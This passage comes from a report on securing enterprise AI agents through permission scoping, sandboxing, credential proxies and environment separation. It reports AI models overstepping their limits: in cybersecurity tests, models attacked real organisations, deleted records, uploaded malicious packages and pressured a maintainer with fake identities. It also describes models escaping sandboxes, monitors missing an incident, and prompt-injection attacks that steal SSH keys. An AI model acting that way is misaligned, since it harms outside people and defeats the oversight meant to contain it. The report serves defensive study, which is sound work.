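where *D* is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity. In the example, finance and engineering both belong to operations, one level below the top. For sensitive resources with *F* = 1.75, the span between them is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. Two equally sensitive resources within the finance controls team, three levels down, have a span of only 1.75/128, or about 0.01. The company chooses how large a span deserves an arrow.

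The analysis then flags any agent that can influence either the agent that approves its access or an agent whose access it approves. It also flags chains of influence that connect areas the company wants to keep apart.

An arrow shows only that influence is possible, and Parisel's example is constructed, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in real companies. Where most agents share one ticket system, the method could produce a long list of warnings. The calculation is manageable, since fifty agents with 100 permitted actions each give at most 50 × 49 × 100² = 24.5 million pairs to compare. The slow part is recording which approvals unlock which resources and how sensitive each one is.

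When one system runs all the agents, it can also limit them together as they work. Shi and colleagues applied a single Progent policy to a coordinator and six specialist agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without it. *Authority Is Not a String*, a September 2026 paper on coding agents, sets an access limit for the whole task before any agent reads repository text or tool results, and helper agents can receive only access within that limit. Neither approach helps much if two departments run their agents separately and nobody has noticed that both use the same queue.

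### Ambiguous requests and wrongly refused work

Suppose Priya types, "Sort out Harlow's failed invoices." She might want an explanation, a restarted payment or a change to the bank details on file, so a model that sets the agent's permissions from her words may grant too little access or too much. With too little, the agent stops halfway through the task, and with too much, it can change a customer's bank details when Priya only wanted an explanation.

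Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests can leave Progent's policies too permissive. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm. This would probably help Priya, though it adds a step to every request, even clear ones. The benchmarks may understate the problem, because Shi and colleagues attribute Progent's strong initial policies partly to how clearly many of the test requests state their goals.

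Wrong refusals can also add up over a task. If a system wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate calls and the errors are independent, a task with 12 calls has about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of at least one wrong refusal. The agent may then find another acceptable route, or it may turn to a broader tool, as agents in ToolPrivBench often did after an error. Counting only completed tasks would miss these detours. The table shows what the evaluations measured.

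| System | Who sets the limits | Successful attacks | Completed tasks | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, plus any company rules | Measured | Measured | No separate count |
| MiniScope | A solver, with the user's approval | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| SEAGENT | The platform's owners | Measured | Measured | Measured as false alarms |
| PAuth | Each service, from the user's request | Measured as altered calls | Measured as tasks accepted | Measured |
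| Iyer and Babu's tool hiding | Developers, who label each tool | Measured | Measured | Measured as tasks lost because a tool stayed hidden |
| Elastic least privilege | The agent's owner and the security team | Untested | Untested | Untested |

All of these tests used benchmarks or generated requests, not a company's own work. A platform's owner could get more relevant figures by running one of these systems for a few weeks without letting it block anything, then checking which calls it would have refused. Automatic limits can also be combined with fixed ones. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a maximum level of access for each role, a classifier that assesses the current task, and a list of forbidden combinations. The role's maximum still applies if the classifier allows too much access, but if it allows too little, somebody has to notice and grant the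 missing access before the work can continue.

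## What does a sandbox contain, and where does it fail?

An agent that can run code can open files on its host computer, start programs and contact outside addresses without calling any tool on the platform's list. A sandbox limits those actions directly, regardless of the task or how the model interprets it.

### Files, network and processes

A sandbox's file limits determine which folders the agent's code may read and which it may change. Its network limits determine which addresses the code can contact. Its process limits determine which other running programs the code may communicate with, how many new ones it may start, and how much memory and processor time they may use.

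A sandbox's limits have to cover everything the agent starts, since a single command to run a test suite can launch dozens of programs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox the company built for its coding agent, Claude Code, partly to reduce approval requests. In this sandbox, any script or program that a command launches has the same limits as the command. Otherwise, the agent could get around the limits by writing a script.

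Process limits also contain accidents. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) cites a two-week test in which agents turned brief requests into background programs that had no stopping condition. A cap on processes and memory keeps such a program from using up the machine's resources.

### An agent tries to send a key

Suppose Marta's coding agent is working on the parser bug and opens the documentation for a package the parser uses. An outsider has hidden an instruction there to find the SSH key in Marta's home folder and send it to an outside address. An SSH key is a credential that developers use to log in to servers and code hosts. The agent treats the instruction as part of its task and runs one command to read the key and another to send it.

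| Limits in force | Reading the key | Sending the key | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Anything Marta's account can do |
| Files only | Fails | Nothing to send | Send out the project's code and any password stored with it |
| Network only | Works | Fails | Change Marta's other files, including her programs' settings |
| Files and network | Fails | Fails | Damage the project, or send its contents to an approved address |

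File limits alone are enough to protect this key, but they don't stop the agent from sending out anything it is allowed to read, which for a coding agent must include the code.

Network limits alone don't fully protect the key. The agent can still change the settings of programs that Marta runs outside the sandbox, which have full network access. The next time she opens one of these programs, it could send the key. Anthropic considers both file and network limits necessary because without file limits, a hijacked agent could easily escape the sandbox and get network access.

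With both limits in place, the theft fails even if the model follows the attacker's instruction. The defence doesn't depend on recognising the instruction as hostile, which is a considerable advantage if David C is right that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

### What the agent's code shares with the host

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start processes and use the network. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach. This matters because a flaw in that kernel could let the code escape the sandbox.

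The lightest kind of sandbox runs the program on the ordinary machine and has the kernel block some of its requests. Claude Code's sandbox does this with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux tool of this kind that needs no administrator rights.

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the network but still uses the host's kernel. Ghosh (2026) notes in *Tracekit Box* that a kernel bug in one container therefore affects all of them. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's requests before anything reaches the host. A small virtual machine, such as one run by Firecracker, has its own complete kernel and simulated hardware, so code inside it would have to break through the virtualisation layer to reach the host.

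The start-up times below are Wang and Zheng's approximate figures.

| Type of sandbox | What it shares with the host | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions (Sandlock) | The kernel, and any host files the rules allow | 6 ms |
| Operating-system restrictions (bubblewrap, firejail) | The kernel, and any host files the rules allow | 30 ms |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The physical hardware, through a virtualisation layer | 100 ms |
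| gVisor | The host's kernel, but only through gVisor's own | 200 ms |
| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The kernel | 300 ms |

Wang and Zheng compared Sandlock with Docker on their own workstation, where Sandlock was 44 times as fast from start to finish. The other figures are best treated as approximate, but they show that stronger isolation doesn't have to mean a slower start. The virtual machine has its own kernel and still starts sooner than the Docker container, whose file and network setup suits services that run for days.

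These delays matter if the platform starts a new sandbox for every command. Wang and Zheng say an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 a minute, Docker would add 9 seconds to each minute of work, Firecracker 3 seconds and Sandlock about 0.2. Starting one sandbox per task removes most of the delay, but anything harmful one command leaves behind is still there for the next. Ghosh gives each job its own virtual machine. His full test, which downloads the system image, boots the machine and runs 13 checks, takes 28.5 seconds, so boot time may be a small part of the wait.

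Once running, Sandlock had no measurable effect on the speed of Redis, a fast database. Maiti reports that at a healthcare technology company with nine agents in production, gVisor added about 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond, so the connection delay was at most 1% of that wait, and the agents didn't depend on fast file reads. But slower reads might well delay an agent that compiles a large program. Wang and Zheng warn that gVisor can also cause compatibility problems with the tools programmers use to build software.

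The type of sandbox a company needs depends on what it expects to run. Wang and Zheng assume the host's kernel is sound and leave attacks on it out of scope. That is reasonable for an agent that might misuse ordinary commands by mistake or because it follows hidden instructions, but not for unknown code that someone may have written to attack the kernel. Anthropic recommends a virtual machine for kernel-level separation, and a company can also run a lighter sandbox inside one.

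### Letting some traffic out

Few agents can work without network access. Marta's agent has to reach the code host and the sites that supply software packages. The usual solution is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the agent. The sandbox has no other route out, and the proxy checks each destination against a list of approved ones.

When Claude Code requests a new destination, the proxy asks the user. Ghosh's Tracekit Box is stricter. Its virtual machine has no network card, and a request for an unlisted destination waits up to two minutes for someone on the host to approve it. Its proxy also refuses private addresses, including those of a company's internal services, even if they are on the list.

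Maiti describes a separate list of permitted services for each type of agent. Research and development agents can reach the model provider, GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents can reach the model provider, Slack and Telegram. These lists need maintenance because large services change their IP addresses and developers ask for temporary exceptions.

Approving a whole site can also give an agent more access than it needs. If Marta's agent is allowed to contact GitHub, it may be able to reach an attacker's repository there as well as hers. Wang and Zheng's tool can therefore limit which types of request the agent makes and which parts of the site it reaches, for example by allowing downloads but not uploads. But most web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy must decrypt it to apply these rules. Everything the agent sends, including passwords, then passes through the proxy in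 readable form, which makes the proxy itself worth attacking.

A list of approved destinations cannot prevent leaks through a destination on that list, as EchoLeak showed. Ghosh acknowledges the same limit in Tracekit Box, which restricts where the agent can connect but not what it sends.

Splitting a task into stages can help. Wang and Zheng describe one stage that reads outsiders' text without network access, and another that has network access but never sees that text. Marta's agent could read the package's documentation in the first stage and download the package in the second. This works well if the first stage passes on only something simple, such as a package name and version number. If it passes on a free-form summary, the summary may still contain the hidden instruction.

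### Keeping credentials outside

The agent still needs a credential to send its fix to the code host, and an attacker who gets a hidden instruction to the agent can reach anything inside the sandbox. Maiti found 12 API keys in one agent's command-line settings, and a second agent kept all its credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read.

A credential proxy lets the agent use a key without receiving it. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent sends its code changes to a proxy outside the sandbox, along with a limited credential made for that proxy. The proxy checks the credential and confirms that the changes are going to the permitted branch of the repository, then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. Cloudflare's gateway does something similar to keep model providers' keys off employees' laptops.

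Tracekit Box gives the agent a meaningless placeholder instead of the real key. The host replaces the placeholder with the real key only in requests to specified sites, and only in one part of the request. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks it. The proxy also removes the real key from replies, in case a service repeats it.

A hijacked agent can't steal a key it never receives, but it can still make requests that the proxy will approve. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token behind a proxy, the coding agent would not have found the token in a file. But a proxy that forwarded every request to Railway would still have attached the token to the deletion request. The proxy therefore has to check what each request does, as Claude Code's proxy does for branches. Maiti's proxy also limits the number, destination and size of an agent's requests.

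### What the boundary leaves exposed

A coding agent must be able to change its project, so it can also delete code or add a flaw. Some project files pose a further risk because other programs run them automatically later, outside the sandbox. Anthropic offers a separate tool that puts a whole program in a sandbox and blocks changes to many such files by default. On Linux, the tool lists the protected files once, at launch, so it doesn't cover files the agent creates afterwards. Anthropic advises reviewing those files after an unattended run.

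It is safer for an agent to work on a copy of the project. Sandlock can hold the agent's changes aside so that someone can inspect them before keeping or discarding them. Tracekit Box leaves credential files out of the copy and screens each changed file before writing it to the real project. With either tool, someone still has to review the code.

Tools can also run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands that Claude runs, but file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run directly on the host. Marta could turn the sandbox on and reasonably assume that it covered these too. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandboxing tool.

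Even that doesn't protect remote systems that the agent has permission to change. A sandbox also doesn't stop prompts and the files the agent reads from going to Anthropic or whichever company runs the model.

Any sandbox can be misconfigured, so it matters what happens when its settings are missing or broken. Anthropic's separate tool blocks network access if it finds no settings file and does not start if the file is invalid. Engineers call this failing closed. By contrast, in a series of tests disclosed in 2026, a misconfiguration left the network open.

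### Test environments that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and gave a fuller assessment.

The same outside partner had built all four tests. Each gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. The four incidents took place over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

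Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

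Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. A later search of about 481 million found no further cases as serious as these four.

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company. Still, Anthropic believes none of the attacks would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Monitoring the models' reasoning was a poor substitute for that isolation. When Anthropic later tested new monitors of this kind, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them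 to treat the environment as simulated.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026 using seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It had intentionally allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

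Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, although most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a sandbox, which helped contain the agent. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

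AISI's sandbox kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, and no agent broke out of it. The problems arose through the network access that AISI had permitted. That access also weakened the separation between runs, because one agent left public messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, an error in the instructions had also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

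Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, contrasts AISI's incident with one at OpenAI, where models defeated the controls around them. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writes that OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in their only permitted network exit. A company that filters traffic through a proxy therefore needs to keep that proxy as secure as the rest of the sandbox. In Anthropic's incidents, the internet connection was already open, so no such break-in was needed.

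These results don't show how often an office agent would do the same. The tests asked models to hack into computers, and Anthropic and AISI had both removed safeguards that customers' models normally have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying those figures to real systems, but 30% is still far too high to rely on the model instead of the boundary.

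### What the testers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests with no internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the key for that connection is kept outside the sandbox. Testers must verify the set-up before each test. They should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable.

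Anthropic recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the model can still follow the first instruction, but the second is false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it finds is real.

AISI is adding finer network controls to its cybersecurity tests and will require a positive reason for granting internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. Its existing security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

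Many company agents need outside services, so they can't run offline. But a platform's owner can still copy the check before each run by starting the sandbox, trying to reach an address that should be blocked, and refusing to give the agent any work if the connection succeeds. This takes seconds and would probably have exposed the fault in Anthropic's four cases.

OpenAI had a second failure in September, when an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and kept running for two and a half hours, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Ghosh notes that the agent used a path the network filter didn't cover. In October, OpenAI cut off its most advanced models' internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model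 training environment* adds that the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Virtual machines are the strongest common type of sandbox, but a capable enough model can evidently escape them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) organises the company's defences by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely when staff start using them, and adds protection against misuse after public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says training now takes place offline and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also wants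 developers to produce a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as an aspiration, since nobody can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

The emergency stop is a system called Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that monitoring software sends Control Room the identifier of any job that should stop. The next time the job requests output from the model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the servers cache earlier permissions. Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs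 it covers.

Thirty-five seconds is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 35 seconds start only when the stop order arrives, after someone or something has noticed the problem. Even with an immediate alarm, a 35-second stop could have come too late for the PocketOS database. Actions that fast have to be blocked before they run. Anthropic's new classifier for test environments works this way. When it detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

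## How do separate environments keep experimentation fast?

Staff and agents can do almost anything inside an experimental environment because it contains nothing that the company can't replace or that would cause serious harm if leaked. Deleting a database there does little harm if the customer records are invented and somebody can rebuild it in a minute. The strict checks apply when staff or agents want to take something out of the environment.

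*Minions* describes coding agents that work this way at Stripe, a payments company. An engineer usually starts one from a chat message, and it works alone until it has a code change ready for review. Each agent runs on a "devbox", a cloud machine loaded with Stripe's code and test services. The devbox has no real user data, no access to production and no open route to the internet, so Stripe gives the agent full permissions there and skips confirmation prompts. A mistake can ruin only one devbox, which the engineer can throw away. Stripe prepares a pool of devboxes in advance, so a new one is ready within 10 seconds.

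Stripe controls changes leaving the devbox much more strictly than the agent's work inside it. Some checks run as ordinary code at fixed points, so the model can't skip them. A first check on the devbox takes less than five seconds, and then a selection from more than three million automated tests runs on the change. If a test fails and has no automatic fix, the agent gets one more try. After the second round, the work goes back to the engineer whatever the result. Stripe also requires human review of every change. Each week, more than 1,300 changes with no human-written code pass this review and are merged into Stripe's code.

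Stripe's agents work freely except when they call tools that reach beyond the devbox. They can call these tools from a central collection of nearly 500, but a separate control stops them from using the tools destructively. Each agent gets only a small selection by default, because Stripe finds that agents perform best with fewer tools.

Stripe doesn't report how many bad changes got through or how much time the system saves overall. Some of the work has moved to review. How I AI, a podcast that interviewed a Stripe engineer, notes that faster coding makes review the bottleneck. If each of those 1,300 changes took 15 minutes to review, that would add up to 325 hours a week.

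### What an agent may do in each environment

Software teams write and change programs in a development environment, check them in a test environment and run them for customers in production. Many add staging, where they rehearse a release. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) tell organisations to segregate all four and to modify software only in development. An agent that finds a fault in production should therefore prepare the fix in development and send it through the usual checks. The agent in the Prisma accident worked directly on the live database instead.

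Separation has to work in both directions. According to Tenable's *Separate Test Environments*, a copy of an older NIST control, activity in the test environment must not affect the live system, and live information must not accidentally enter the test environment. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token its agent found also worked in production, so the two weren't really separate.

Suppose Priya wants an agent that sorts failed invoices by cause each morning and drafts a reply to each customer. A company could divide the work as follows.

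| Environment | Data | What the agent may do | What the environment prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Invented customers and invoices | Install software, and change or delete anything | Contact with company systems or outsiders |
| Test | Masked invoices and a set of hostile emails | Work through prepared cases | Changes to the tests |
| Staging | Invented data in a copy of the live set-up | Use test versions of the real tools, and send email to a dummy mailbox | Use of any production credential |
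| Production | Real cases | Read failed invoices and their case notes, and save drafts | Sending replies, changing bank details or editing its own code |

The platform's owner can check the separation by trying every development credential on the production database. If any of them works, the agent shouldn't start.

### Choosing the data for an experiment

Priya's agent needs realistic invoices, and the quickest way to get them is to copy real ones. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires organizations to approve, document and control any use of live data before production, and notes that test or dummy data can reduce the risk. A company also has several options between live and dummy data. The ratings below are rough judgements.

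| Data | Realism | Risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (invented records) | Limited to problems somebody thought of | Very low | Short, once somebody has written a generator |
| Masked (real records with identifying details replaced) | Good for figures and dates, weaker for written notes | Moderate, because the remaining details may identify a customer | Moderate at first, then short |
| Sample of real records | Good for common cases, poor for rare ones | High, but for fewer customers | An approval and an extraction |
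| Full copy | Very good on the day of copying | As high as production for leaks | Long, if the company protects the copy properly |
| Read-only connection to production | Complete and current | High for leaks, low for damage | Quick to connect, but needs careful approval |

Synthetic data is the best place to start, but it leaves out oddities its creators are unlikely to think of, such as an account number typed into the address field. Masked real data keeps these oddities. If masking always replaces a real account number with the same false one, Priya's agent can still match invoices to payments. But an unusual amount on a known date may be enough to identify Harlow Foods, and the case notes may mention the company by name.

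A sample exposes fewer customers, but it can easily miss an important case. If a fault affects one invoice in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no affected invoice.

A full copy of the live database cancels much of the protection that a separate environment provides. The live database survives if an agent deletes the copy, but a leak from the copy harms customers as much as a leak from production. NIST therefore requires an environment that holds live data to have the same level of protection as the data itself. That means production's access lists, network limits and logs, and probably its waiting times. Adding these controls takes away the freedom that made the environment useful, while leaving them out puts every customer's details in the place with the weakest controls. If ten teams each take a copy, the company also has ten more databases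 to protect and to search when a customer asks it to delete their details.

A read-only connection avoids the copy and would have stopped the Prisma accident. But it links the experiment to production, so an agent with internet access could still send out whatever it read. A badly written query could also slow the live database for everyone else.

Telling staff not to bring in real data, as Microsoft does for its experimental workspaces, is a weak safeguard. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Limitation of Production Data Use* calls for technical barriers such as network segmentation and access controls. Priya could build with synthetic data, test with masked data, and see real cases only in a small trial under production rules.

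### Does isolation make the work faster?

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in internal use. By default, Claude Code needs permission to change a file or run most commands. With the sandbox on, it can run commands freely within set limits and needs permission only to go beyond them. Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many.

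The figure is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say how many developers or tasks it covers or how the company made the comparison. It also measures the number of permission requests, not the time lost to them, and fifty quick clicks may delay work less than one request that goes unanswered for an hour. A vendor could eliminate requests by simply turning them off, so the reduction is only useful if the sandbox reliably limits what the tool can do. Simon Willison, a programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code*, described the cloud version as effectively Claude Code with permission checks skipped, running inside Anthropic's container.

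Many developers still don't use a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one.

The 35 people who had never used a sandbox could give more than one reason. Most (21) had never considered one, 11 knew of no good option, and 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. People who had tried a sandbox were more likely to complain about practical problems. Among the 33 current and former users, 8 disliked having to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch, 8 had trouble with network connections, and 7 found sharing files with the sandbox hard or slow. Six of the seven who stopped using one said the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

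Prasakis calls the survey informal. He found respondents through his professional network, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so he thinks sandbox use elsewhere is probably much lower. But seven of the people who had "never used" a sandbox said the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If they were using it, the share of sandbox users rises from 38% to 49%.

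Prasakis built SideKernel, a sandbox for Mac computers, to remove the most common annoyances. One command starts a small virtual machine with the current folder, the developer's Claude Code settings and a working login. A second command saves newly installed software for next time. He checked five sandboxes, including SideKernel, for 23 conveniences. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12 each. Prasakis designed and ran these tests himself, and they record whether a feature exists, not how easy it is to use.

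Some of SideKernel's conveniences reduce protection. The agent can destroy anything in the shared folder. The network switch either allows all traffic or blocks everything except Claude's own service, so a developer who needs one package site has to allow all traffic.

A company platform can avoid much of the adoption problem by making isolation the default. If the platform starts every agent in a ready-made environment, as Stripe's does, users don't have to think of using a sandbox. Better software won't help the 21 people who had never thought of using one.

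### What staff may build without asking

Most employees aren't programmers, and they need rules for when an experiment requires someone else's permission. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* sets out the rules for the company's own staff. *Getting Started*, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), sets out the rules for the agency's AIBots platform, where public officers build chatbots that answer from uploaded documents.

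| | Microsoft | AIBots |
|---|---|---|
| What staff may build without review | Agents that only find and present information, using the simplest tools | Chatbots on subjects that aren't high-risk |
| Early sharing | Up to 10 people, for agents in a personal developer environment | A selected group of testers |
| What triggers a review | Publishing a custom agent in the company catalogue | A high-risk subject, such as health, law or security, or release to a whole agency or all of government |
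| What the review involves | Security, privacy, accessibility, responsible AI and the building environment | Approval, with test results required before full release |

Microsoft creates personal environments automatically and blocks certain actions in them. Staff must request shared environments, which allow more connections and require more reviews. In slides from April, Microsoft (2026) sorts agents into four colours by their data, permissions and actions. Microsoft approves green agents automatically and lets staff publish yellow ones while the review continues. Amber agents must wait for approval, and red ones need a special exception. The yellow group is a sensible compromise, because a fairly safe agent can be useful while reviewers finish their work.

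Microsoft's reviewers also consider whether an agent uses the access of the person asking or of the person who built it. If Priya's manager shared an agent that used the manager's own access, Priya could ask it about files she can't open.

Microsoft sells these tools, and its guide doesn't report how long reviews take or how often they find a problem. It lists "enablement velocity" among its measures but gives no results for it. Without these figures, another company can copy the rules but can't tell how much they would slow its work.

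AIBots spread quickly. According to GovTech's *AIBots*, 40,000 users in 115 agencies created 12,000 bots and sent a million messages between August 2024 and February 2025. That is about 83 messages per bot, so many were presumably small trials that their makers soon dropped. Dropping a bot wastes little work if it takes less than 15 minutes to build. GovTech limits the possible harm by capping the classification of uploaded files at "Restricted/Sensitive-Normal", according to its *FAQs*.

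The weak point is that officers decide for themselves whether a bot is high-risk, and GovTech makes them responsible for seeking approval. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that answers from a few files but would be too loose for an agent that changes records. *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (The Star, June 2026) reported that GovTech was developing a registry to track agents' owners and activities.

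The Pentagon has moved faster, with staff building more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says staff can share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment", so an agent can go from first attempt to daily use in the same environment. Safety depends heavily on the limits of the whole platform, which the department has authorised for unclassified work, and on people checking what the agents draft.

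### Taking one experiment to production

Priya's invoice agent now works well on masked data, and her team wants to use it every morning. The platform owner could ask for a one-page record like this before release.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Owners | Priya, with a colleague in finance as the second owner |
| Purpose | Sort failed invoices by cause and draft replies |
| Live data | Failed invoices from the past week and the matching case notes |
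| Actions | Save drafts, with no permission to send them |
| Credentials | A new service account for this job only |
| Hostile tests | Hidden instructions, tool errors and requests for other customers' details |
| First release | Five support staff for two weeks |
| Switch-off | Either owner can stop the job, and the security team can revoke the account |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if the agent's access changes |

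The data review should start from what the job needs, not from what Priya can open. An old mistake lets her read the export of every customer's bank details, and the agent shouldn't inherit that access. Someone from finance can spot this more easily than Priya, who may not know the file exists.

No credential from the experiment should move to production. By the end of development, Priya may have pasted keys into scripts and settings she no longer remembers. It is safer to rebuild the agent for production from the reviewed code and instructions, then issue new credentials with only the permissions listed in the record.

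Priya's team could add a hostile test in which a customer email contains a hidden instruction to include another customer's account number in the reply. If the model ignores the instruction, the team has learned only that it resisted that wording. The team should also use the agent's credentials to make the forbidden request directly and confirm that the database rejects it. OpenAI recommends checking that the controls prevent harm and that responders can stop the agent. It also advises companies to practise responding to a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before they give an agent broad autonomy.

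If the trial goes well, the team may want the agent to send routine replies itself. OpenAI calls the checks before such a change an expansion gate. The company should document how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions require approval. The security team should also confirm that somebody has approved the extra authority and that monitoring and recovery will still work.

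The answers show that the change to Priya's agent is large. Customers write some of the text that influences it, and nobody can recall an email once it is sent. A bad draft only wasted a minute of somebody's time, but a bad reply could disclose an account number. The company might therefore let the agent send only a standard notice to the customer whose case is open, and keep requiring human approval for everything else. OpenAI advises a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run.

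### How temporary things become permanent

Many experiments never go through these steps. Priya shows the prototype to two colleagues, who start using it every morning. Six months later, the team depends on a program that still runs in a development environment under Priya's own account, and nobody decided to make it a live service. Labels can also lag behind actual use. One GovTech page still called AIBots a "proof of concept" in 2026, after tens of thousands of officers had used it. A company that sets its checks by such labels would check a widely used service too lightly, though the label doesn't mean AIBots' own controls were weak.

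Credentials also outlast the work they were made for. The PocketOS token was still in a file when an agent searched for a key. Temporary access has the same problem because the person who asked for it has no reason to report that they've finished. SIMP's *NIST 800-53 Rev4*, a copy of an older edition of NIST's controls, requires systems to automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a set period.

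Microsoft similarly deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves, and it requires teams to confirm periodically that they still need theirs. Its general policy is that every agent has two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, although the April slides exempt the simplest agents from enforced ownership. Some of the automation for finding and handling ownerless agents was only planned at that point.

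Automatic deletion can do damage if colleagues rely on an agent whose owner has left. A platform can reduce this risk by switching the agent off first and deleting it a month later, so that anyone who needs it has time to say so. For experiments, a reasonable limit might be 30 days with one extension, after which the owner either starts moving the work to production or lets the environment close. Every credential issued to the environment should expire the day it closes, because deleting an agent does not disable a key that somebody has copied elsewhere.

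## Who should approve an agent's riskier actions?

Some useful actions fall outside an agent's standing limits. Marta's coding agent may need to delete old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository, and Priya's invoice agent may need to send a reply instead of saving a draft. A sandbox reduces the number of requests for approval, and a policy written before the task can settle some of them, but a few always remain. A person, a fixed rule or a second AI model can decide whether to approve an action.

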